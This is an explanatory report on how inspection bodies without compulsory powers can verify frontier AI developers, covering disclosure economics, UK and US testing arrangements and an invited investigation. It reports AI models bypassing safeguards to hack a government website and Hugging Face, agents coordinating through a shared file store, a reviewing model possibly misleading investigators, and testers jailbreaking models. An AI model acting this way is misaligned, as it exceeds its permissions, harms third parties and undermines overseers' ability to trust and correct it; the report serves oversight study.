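# Verification of AI developers by inspection bodies that cannot compel records

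## What it takes to verify an AI developer's compliance

An inspection body is a public or private organisation that checks whether others keep a rule or a promise. Several now check frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of these bodies lack compulsory power, which is a legal right to obtain records, access or testimony, backed by a penalty or by force. Suppose an inspector without this power asks a developer for its incident log, the internal list of occasions when a model misbehaved, leaked data or was obtained by people who should not have had it, and a month later has received no answer. The company may be hiding a breach, but it may also have a cautious legal department or no log at all. How much the inspector can still find out depends on the kind of record, the legal consequences of refusing, and how developers with nothing to hide usually respond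 to such requests.

Verification means gathering enough evidence to tell whether a developer keeps a stated rule, including evidence the developer would rather not give. Evaluation is narrower and means testing what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose a rule requires a company, before releasing any new model, to test whether it can help with biological weapons. An evaluator can run such a test on the model the company supplies and report a score. A verifier must also establish that customers get that same model, that the company ran its own test before the release, and that it released no other model untested.

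In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four tasks. The inspector has to confirm that the developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims, that those models have the properties the rule requires, that known data centres were not used for anything undeclared, and that no hidden data centres exist. Evaluating models covers only the second task, and the researchers note that even a perfect set of tests is no use to an inspector who does not know that a model exists. A developer that cheats will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught, so good work on three of the tasks does little to make up for a gap in the fourth.

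Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. So even a willing developer cannot yet prove everything an inspector might want to know.

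### What an outsider can check

Verifying that an AI developer follows the rules mostly requires records of its training compute, internal test results, models used only inside the company, security measures and incidents.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and some rules apply only above a threshold. Outsiders can find large data centres, partly from satellite images, but Baker and colleagues stress that locating a data centre is far from knowing what runs in it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the two as separate problems for the same reason. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets out one answer to the second problem, called compute accounting. It needs the developer's help, because the developer must produce verifiable receipts for every job its chips have run, show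 that none of them contributed to a forbidden training run, and show that the jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. If the receipts cover only 70% of capacity, the other 30% could conceal a large run.

Monitoring equipment reduces that dependence but does not remove it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the inspector records timestamped hashes of all traffic into and out of the data centre. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it is practically impossible to turn back into the data. The developer must later show that its declared jobs match the hashes. If it declines, the inspector has a trustworthy record that traffic passed at certain times, but can tell very little about what the data centre was doing.

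Internal test results are easier to check in one respect. If a company claims that its public model refuses to help with weapons, anyone with an account can try it. But outsiders cannot see the company's unpublished tests. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A dishonest developer might also recognise testers from their prompts or internet addresses and serve them a better-behaved model, although Baker and colleagues think testers may be hard to recognise. What else a tester can check depends on how much access to the model the developer grants.

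Outsiders know almost nothing about models that a company uses only internally. Checks on public products cannot reveal these models, and a model can do harm without reaching a customer, for instance if its developer uses it for unsafe research. Full compute accounting would show that the chips had been in use, but not what they were used for. Apart from that, the evidence has to come from people who work at the company.

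The same goes for much of security. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblowers are well placed to reveal whether most employees follow security practices that plainly affect their daily work. They are presumably less able to report on a control that only a few engineers see. Unlike interviews on company premises, whistleblowing does not need the employer's consent, which is a great advantage for a weak inspection body. Its reliability is unclear, since it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

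An inspector can use outside reports to show that an incident log is incomplete, but not that it is complete. Some incidents hurt people outside the company, and the victims may talk. If the inspector knows of such an incident and does not find it in the log, the log is incomplete. Even if every incident the inspector knows of is in the log, others may be missing, because an incident that staff caught in time may leave no trace outside the company. The inspector needs the log to make even this limited check.

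### The steps of power

An inspector that cannot compel a developer to hand over records can only request them. The developer can ignore the request without breaking the law, though it may lose some goodwill, and if it replies, it chooses what to send.

The next step is a legal duty to answer. Under such a duty, failing to reply is itself a breach, even if nobody has set a fine yet. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to treat a party that will not cooperate. The inspector can presume a violation of the underlying rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the rules can define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Under the second approach, the inspector does not have to assume anything about what a withheld log contains, but still does not get to see it.

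A penalty for refusing to hand over records gives the developer a reason to comply, but its size matters a great deal. A company that expects to lose $1 billion in sales if its records come out is better off paying a $10 million fine. A fine that grows with each day of delay makes refusal less attractive. But even under a heavy fine, the developer still assembles the documents, and an inspector who has never been inside the company will struggle to notice a missing page.

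Entry, search and sworn testimony address that weakness because inspectors collect the evidence themselves. They can copy the log from the company's servers, compare it with staff messages from the same weeks and question engineers under oath, which makes a false answer a crime. Inspectors need these powers to have a good chance of discovering that a log was doctored or never kept. Entry requires officials on site and, if the servers are in another country, the permission or help of the host state (the state where the company or site is located).

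The last step is to order the developer to stop selling or using a model, for example until the records arrive. The order produces no evidence by itself, but the developer now loses revenue each week the records are missing, whereas before, the delay only took up the inspector's time. Regulators will hesitate to issue such an order because customers lose a product that may be safe, and developers know this. An order against sales also doesn't affect a model that the company uses only internally, unless the law covers internal use too.

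### What silence proves

Without these powers the inspector has to reason from the silence. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer if one knows how often developers of each kind refuse:

P(breach | refusal) = P(refusal | breach) × P(breach) ÷ P(refusal)

In an invented population of 1,000 developers, one in ten is in breach. Of the 100 in breach, 40 answer the inspector's letter and 60 refuse. Of the 900 compliant developers, 855 (95%) answer and 45 refuse. The inspector receives 105 refusals, 60 of them from developers in breach, so a refusal raises the probability that a developer is in breach from 10% to 60/105, or about 57%.

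If only half of the compliant developers answer, perhaps because their lawyers advise against replying to anything voluntary, there are 450 refusals from compliant developers and 60 from developers in breach. The probability that a developer that refuses is in breach is then 60/510, or about 12%, so the inspector learns almost nothing from a refusal. The developers in breach behaved the same way in both cases, but more compliant developers refused in the second, so a refusal is only 1.2 times as likely from a developer in breach as from a compliant one, down from twelve times in the first.

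A body that can only request records has to know how often compliant developers answer, but there are so few frontier developers that it has little data to estimate this from. Even in the favourable case, refusal is poor grounds for punishment, because 43% of the developers that refused would be compliant.

A duty to answer, backed by a penalty, makes a refusal stronger evidence of breach because few compliant developers would refuse. If 99% of compliant developers answered and 60% of those in breach still refused, a refusal would mean an 87% chance of breach. The penalty would also lead some developers in breach to answer. If it cut their refusal rate to 20%, a refusal would mean about a 69% chance of breach, still well above the figure in the first example, and the inspector would have many more logs.

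### Why silence does not always give bad news away

A well-known argument in economics suggests that developers would disclose their records to an inspector even without a duty to do so. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box of zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's words, the seller does best to reveal the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Applied to incident logs, the argument predicts that the developer with the cleanest log will publish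 it. The developer with the next cleanest log will then publish too, because its silence would look bad, and so on until only the developer with the worst log has nothing to gain by publishing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result in what he calls a persuasion game, and gives a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. The result requires that communication be costless and that the listener be able to detect when the other side is withholding information. In effect, the regulator must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is very nearly what an inspector without compulsory power cannot do. Milgrom also considers a listener who can take in only some of the available facts. In that case the informed side reports its most favourable facts, and the listener can infer only that the unreported facts are no better than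 the worst of the reported ones. An inspector with time to read only ten of two hundred test reports is in much the same position.

The argument weakens when disclosure harms the developer, an objection that Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, trace to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Their equilibrium condition can be applied to a simple example. Suppose developers' safety records are spread evenly from 0 (terrible) to 100 (spotless), and disclosure does a developer harm equivalent to losing 10 points. Then every developer below 20 stays silent, and the audience credits each of them with the group's average, which is 10. A developer at 19 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with 9. Lawsuits, lost trade secrets and security holes that become public are more serious harms than the paperwork. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes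 that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use.

However, Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure can survive even when disclosing is costly, if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. A mediocre firm will then pay to disclose so that it isn't mistaken for a much worse one.

The other failure matters more for the incident log. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's future earnings. One explanation, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, is that the audience cannot tell whether the information exists. A developer with a bad log can therefore pass for one that never kept a log. On the same scale from 0 to 100, with no cost of disclosure, suppose that one developer in five has no log. Every developer with a record below about 31 can then hide among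 them. If only one in twenty has no log, the cut-off falls to about 18. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, similarly finds that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information. This is a good argument for legally requiring AI developers to keep an incident log, even where nobody has the power to seize it, because a developer that said it had no log would be admitting that it had broken the law.

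All of this assumes that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence, which real audiences often fail to do. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information, at least until they had repeated feedback on their mistakes. The senders predicted this accurately on average, and withheld more when they expected receivers to be more credulous. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern in food labelling, where makers of good products disclose voluntarily and makers of bad ones often do not. It predicts the same among AI suppliers, who can advertise their best test scores and say little about safety risks. An inspector who sends one letter a year to a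 handful of developers, and seldom learns what the silent ones withheld, gets very little of the feedback that would correct such mistakes.

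## Testing by consent at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their public release. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, against $10 million for its American counterpart. Its main constraint is a lack of legal power rather than money. It cannot compel a company to provide a model, a document or an answer, so it depends on the company's consent for anything the company does not sell to the public.

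### From a promise to a testing programme

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree that British officials could test their latest models before release. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access". The two sides had negotiated that phrase but not what it meant in practice. The government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have allowed a deeper examination. The companies refused, because other governments could then ask for the same access. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They concluded that keeping the companies friendly was more important than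 pressing them.

The institute followed in November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists leading AI companies among those that agreed to work with the institute. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, counts nine companies that agreed that month to submit frontier models to governments for testing before deployment. None of these agreements was binding.

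In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then its most powerful model, without leaving time for a British test. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to separate procedures in every country and said that his company dealt mainly with the American institute. The British institute gave a more positive account that year, of "real engagement" from the leading companies, but mentioned testing only one frontier model before deployment. It was hard to show that a company had broken its promise of "early or priority access", because the promise set no deadline.

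The institute's access to models did improve. In November 2024, officials said it had tested 16 models (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). TIME found that it had tested at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These three matter most here because anyone with an account can test a model already on sale. By August 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

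### What the testers get and what they find

The testers connect to models that run on the companies' own computers. Some researchers worried that a company that watched the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The two sides therefore agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers enter no classified information, and they ask about a harmless virus when they would rather ask about a dangerous one. The agreement reduces the risk that a company will adjust its model to the tests, but the institute has to trust the companies not to keep logs.

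Companies also let the institute test some models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can measure what the models are able to do. On 1 December 2026 the institute published its results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Each model began with a connected machine and no login details, and had to recover the hash of an administrator's password. Both succeeded in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building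 and securing the network and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

The institute attached many caveats to this result, including that no human defenders were watching the network, one standard Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. These caveats limit what a company can learn from the test about its own defences, but they barely weaken the case for voluntary testing. A government body with no legal powers obtained OpenAI's most capable models with their safeguards off, and told the public something important that it could not have learned as an ordinary customer.

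When a model's safeguards are on, the testers try to break them. A New York Times report of May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes staff using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. They also got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports them to the companies, which try to fix them. There is some evidence that this works, or at least that companies are improving. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models.

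Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but held it back from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

Such tests give a company skilled attackers for free and let it repair its product before criminals find the same holes. But the institute gets much less of the evidence that companies would rather withhold, and it does not learn how they train their models. It performs only the second of the four tasks that Baker and colleagues set out, which is checking the properties of models it already knows about. A test before release also does not establish what customers get. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy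 results, OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released model had stricter safeguards. That may well be true, but the Zero Energy runs cannot confirm it.

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that its tests could not rule out every risk and that, with the access it then had, some necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies. He also said that a purely voluntary system made it hard not to worry about relations with the companies. The institute often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Outsiders cannot tell whether concern for its relations with the companies also influences what it withholds.

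### June to December 2026

The United States government first cut off foreign access in June. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on 9 June, and a related model, Fable 5, to the public. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis Harris and Cho wrote for Congress, the Department of Commerce used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic deny both models to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Taken literally, the order covered the institute's British staff. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to sort them by nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored the models.

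On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved American partners. It did not give the model to the British institute, although similar American bodies had received it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. If Politico's 2024 report about Claude 3 was right, it was at least the second time. According to NDTV Profit, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

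Parliament learned of this from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. He wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. So OpenAI gave the institute its model and Anthropic did not, at around the same time and under the same kind of voluntary agreement.

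On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model because "they're American companies". Neither company commented.

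The British government then lobbied for a reversal, and on 11 October The Telegraph reported that it had succeeded. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute's access to new models was restored after 17 days. That is the interval between the two newspaper reports, and the real interruption may have been longer or shorter. Narayan said that the institute had retained access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss.

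The reversal seems to have held, at least for a time. On 24 October the government promised the institute another £120 million, and OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra for testing before releasing it in November. When asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Two kinds of refusal

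A developer may withhold a model by choice or because its government tells it to, and the reason affects what an inspector can infer. In the invented population of 1,000 developers used earlier, where one in ten was in breach, a refusal was informative only because developers in breach refused more often than the others. If a government instructs all 1,000 to refuse and they all obey, 100 of the refusals come from developers in breach, so the probability of a breach stays at 10%. Such an instruction therefore denies the inspector both the model and whatever it might have learned from the developer's behaviour.

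The June order clearly belongs to the second kind. Mythos 5.1 is harder to classify. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners, which suggests that the decision was not entirely its own. The official's remark about a policy for every new frontier model also suggests this. But OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so either the policy did not stop every company or American testers had already finished with that model. British officials had a different explanation, telling the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

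A developer that does not want to be inspected could also exploit this confusion by saying that it is waiting for its government. An inspector with no right to see the correspondence could not check this claim. Requiring developers to state their reason for a refusal, and to produce any official instruction behind it, would give a body like the institute a modest power that it could use even when it cannot obtain the model.

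### The promised law

Before it won the election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would introduce legislation within a year. Jackson reports that one of the legislation's main purposes was to require companies to keep their voluntary promises to submit models for testing.

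The bill did not appear. In early 2025 anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were delaying it to please the Trump administration. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* found in September 2025 that the government had not even published a consultation. In August 2026 Narayan said ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. Weeks later the system failed in the way critics had expected, and the government responded through diplomacy.

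Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

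The closest thing to a relevant law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it would tighten the rules for essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Most of these organisations are likely victims of an attack. Ministers were also considering adding a duty to report AI incidents and near misses, but Polo warned that it too might apply only to operators of essential services.

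On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 countries to agree on four safeguards for AI, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. In the meantime, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. At the start of December 2026 the institute had no more power to compel a developer than it had in 2023.

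### What a British statute could have done

A statute would probably have helped against the September request, depending on how Parliament wrote it, but hardly at all against the June order.

The simplest law would bar a company from selling a new model in Britain until the institute had tested it. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If these were among the models that the White House wanted to keep from British testers, as ITPro took them to be, the law would have delayed their British launch until the American review and then the British tests were complete. But it would not have affected Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations and so had no British sales of it to lose.

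Parliament could close that gap by attaching the duty to the company, so that any developer doing business in Britain has to submit every frontier model it releases anywhere. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, similarly told ITPro that transparency should be a condition of operating in the country. If withholding Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's own choice, such a law would have given it a strong reason to share the model. The law might also have helped Anthropic resist the White House, since the press described a request, not an order, and a company can more easily decline a request that conflicts with a foreign law. Still, Anthropic knew the risk of a quarrel with Washington, because in February President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology after a dispute over military uses of its models.

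Under the June order, Anthropic could not have supplied the institute's British staff without breaking American law. American authorities can reach the company's headquarters, executives and most of its property, whereas British authorities can reach little more than its British business. Harris and Cho report that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May, so a British fine would have had to be huge to outweigh the American penalties. A British order to stop sales would have achieved nothing, because Anthropic had already switched off both models for everyone.

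Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, where inspectors with search powers could find people and documents without asking the US government. But it belongs to an American company, and an American order could still restrict what that company shares with foreigners.

The strongest argument for a statute may be that it would give the White House some reason not to ask American companies to withhold a model again, since companies that complied would lose British sales. But Britain regained access within weeks by lobbying, and a law might have annoyed the administration whose goodwill it needed. That worry already seems to have delayed the bill in 2025. The worry is reasonable, but it means the institute can test American models only as long as the American government allows it.

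### A hack in Australia

Australia, by contrast, needed to investigate something that had already happened. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Tests shortly before release would have come too late, because the model broke in while OpenAI was still training it. The website's records might show what the model did there, but an investigator would need OpenAI's records of the training run to learn why it did so and whether it had attacked other sites.

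Unlike the British institute, the Australian Parliament can compel evidence, at least within Australia. Its committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, and under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 either house can punish contempt with up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company. An inquiry could use these powers on any staff and documents that OpenAI has in Australia. In practice, it could not force an executive in California to attend or seize logs from an American server without help from the American authorities. It would have to ask OpenAI, much as the British institute does.

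## Voluntary oversight in the United States

American inspectors could easily visit the headquarters of most frontier developers, but up to December 2026 the federal government mostly asked for access instead of demanding it. A unit of the Commerce Department tests models under voluntary agreements, six companies have promised the White House that they will hire their own auditors, and OpenAI has let outside researchers, on negotiated terms, investigate a serious incident.

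### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Commerce Department's unit began in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

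*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these agreements, CAISI can ask for a model before release, but the developer can refuse or withdraw. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody at the companies or elsewhere in government has a legal duty to listen to the testers.

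The centre also has little funding. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* gives its allocation as $10 million a year. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from the American ones. The American centre may have found problems that the companies left out, but outsiders cannot check because the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

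The centre stopped publishing its reports in June 2026. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told it to stop while they implemented a new executive order on model testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The tests continued, but only government officials, and presumably the developer, now see the results. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

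This weakened the main reason for a developer to cooperate. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in *Kicking the Tires* that developers would agree to two or three weeks of voluntary testing before each release because none would want to read in the news that it had bypassed federal tests before a wave of cyberattacks. That only works if the public can find out who bypassed the tests. Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer refused testing or whether its model passed or failed. They also cannot compare a developer's conduct with the government's expectations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the rules remained private after the major developers met officials at the White House in August.

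Developers can legally refuse a test, but refusing may be risky, because in June the government made Anthropic withdraw two models. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before that order, but that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, says the order followed a warning from another company, which had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5. Anthropic had apparently cooperated with the testers and lost its models anyway, and developers have little reason to cooperate if doing so doesn't protect them from such orders.

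The White House has become more involved in the centre. In April it removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and his successor resigned after a few months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

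Critics of this arrangement told AP that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second group has a point, because an adviser is of little use if decision-makers ignore it. But Cairncross's office also made the September request to keep new models from British testers, so the same official would receive the American results and influence whether anyone else could produce a second opinion.

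### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

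The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision. The article still says there is value in the companies' endorsement of a principle familiar from finance and manufacturing, that managers should not be the only people who judge their own controls.

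The government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. CNA lists no date for a first audit report, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

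The accord lets each company choose its own auditor. The signatories promised that the auditor would be independent, but nobody outside the company has to approve the appointment. A company can therefore pick an auditor it expects to be lenient and replace one that turns out to be strict. Auditors will know this, and may press less hard for documents as a result.

The signatories also did not specify which records, interviews or systems an auditor must have access to, so each auditor will have to negotiate access. The auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designed its monitoring to examine one session in a thousand, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring was working as intended, even if it missed nearly everything.

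The reports go to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish them or send them to the government. AP noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. If an auditor finds a breach, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. If the committee does nothing, or the company never hires an auditor, the accord specifies no consequence. No federal law requires such an audit, although states have begun to legislate on the matter. The signatories acknowledged that turning their commitments into law might make sense as the technology develops.

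### Investigators whom the developer invites

The most detailed outside look at a frontier developer's records in 2026 took place at the developer's invitation. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited three researchers to examine its records, two from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report published on 26 August, sets out the researchers' terms of access.

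OpenAI first allowed the researchers two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited them back for two more days on 5 August and another two on 15 August, making six in all. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records.

The two sides agreed on seven questions about which models were involved and how they had behaved. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, although it had described related events before and after those dates. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. *Brief independent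 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that the researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and that checking its claims was also outside their remit.

OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the models' raw written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a file store the agents had used to exchange messages. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times.

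The two return visits made a large difference. During the first four days, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They complained in a draft that this set was incomplete, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a much simpler search. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have had to publish from less than a quarter of what they eventually saw. They had no right to the extra records, but they had some leverage, because if they reported that records were missing, the report would be worth less to the company that commissioned the exercise.

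The researchers also checked for gaps by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic. An inspector with only an incident log cannot make this comparison, because it requires two sets of records of the same events. Both sets came from OpenAI, so the check would catch careless omissions more easily than determined deception. The researchers noticed no sign that anyone had edited the transcripts before handing them over, but beyond that they relied on OpenAI's word.

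The investigators could not examine the model behind about 95% of the agents, which was the most important gap in their access. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers had no access either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the model under different conditions. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the model, citing intellectual property. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than a hundred in the private version.

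Six days was also far too short for three people to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

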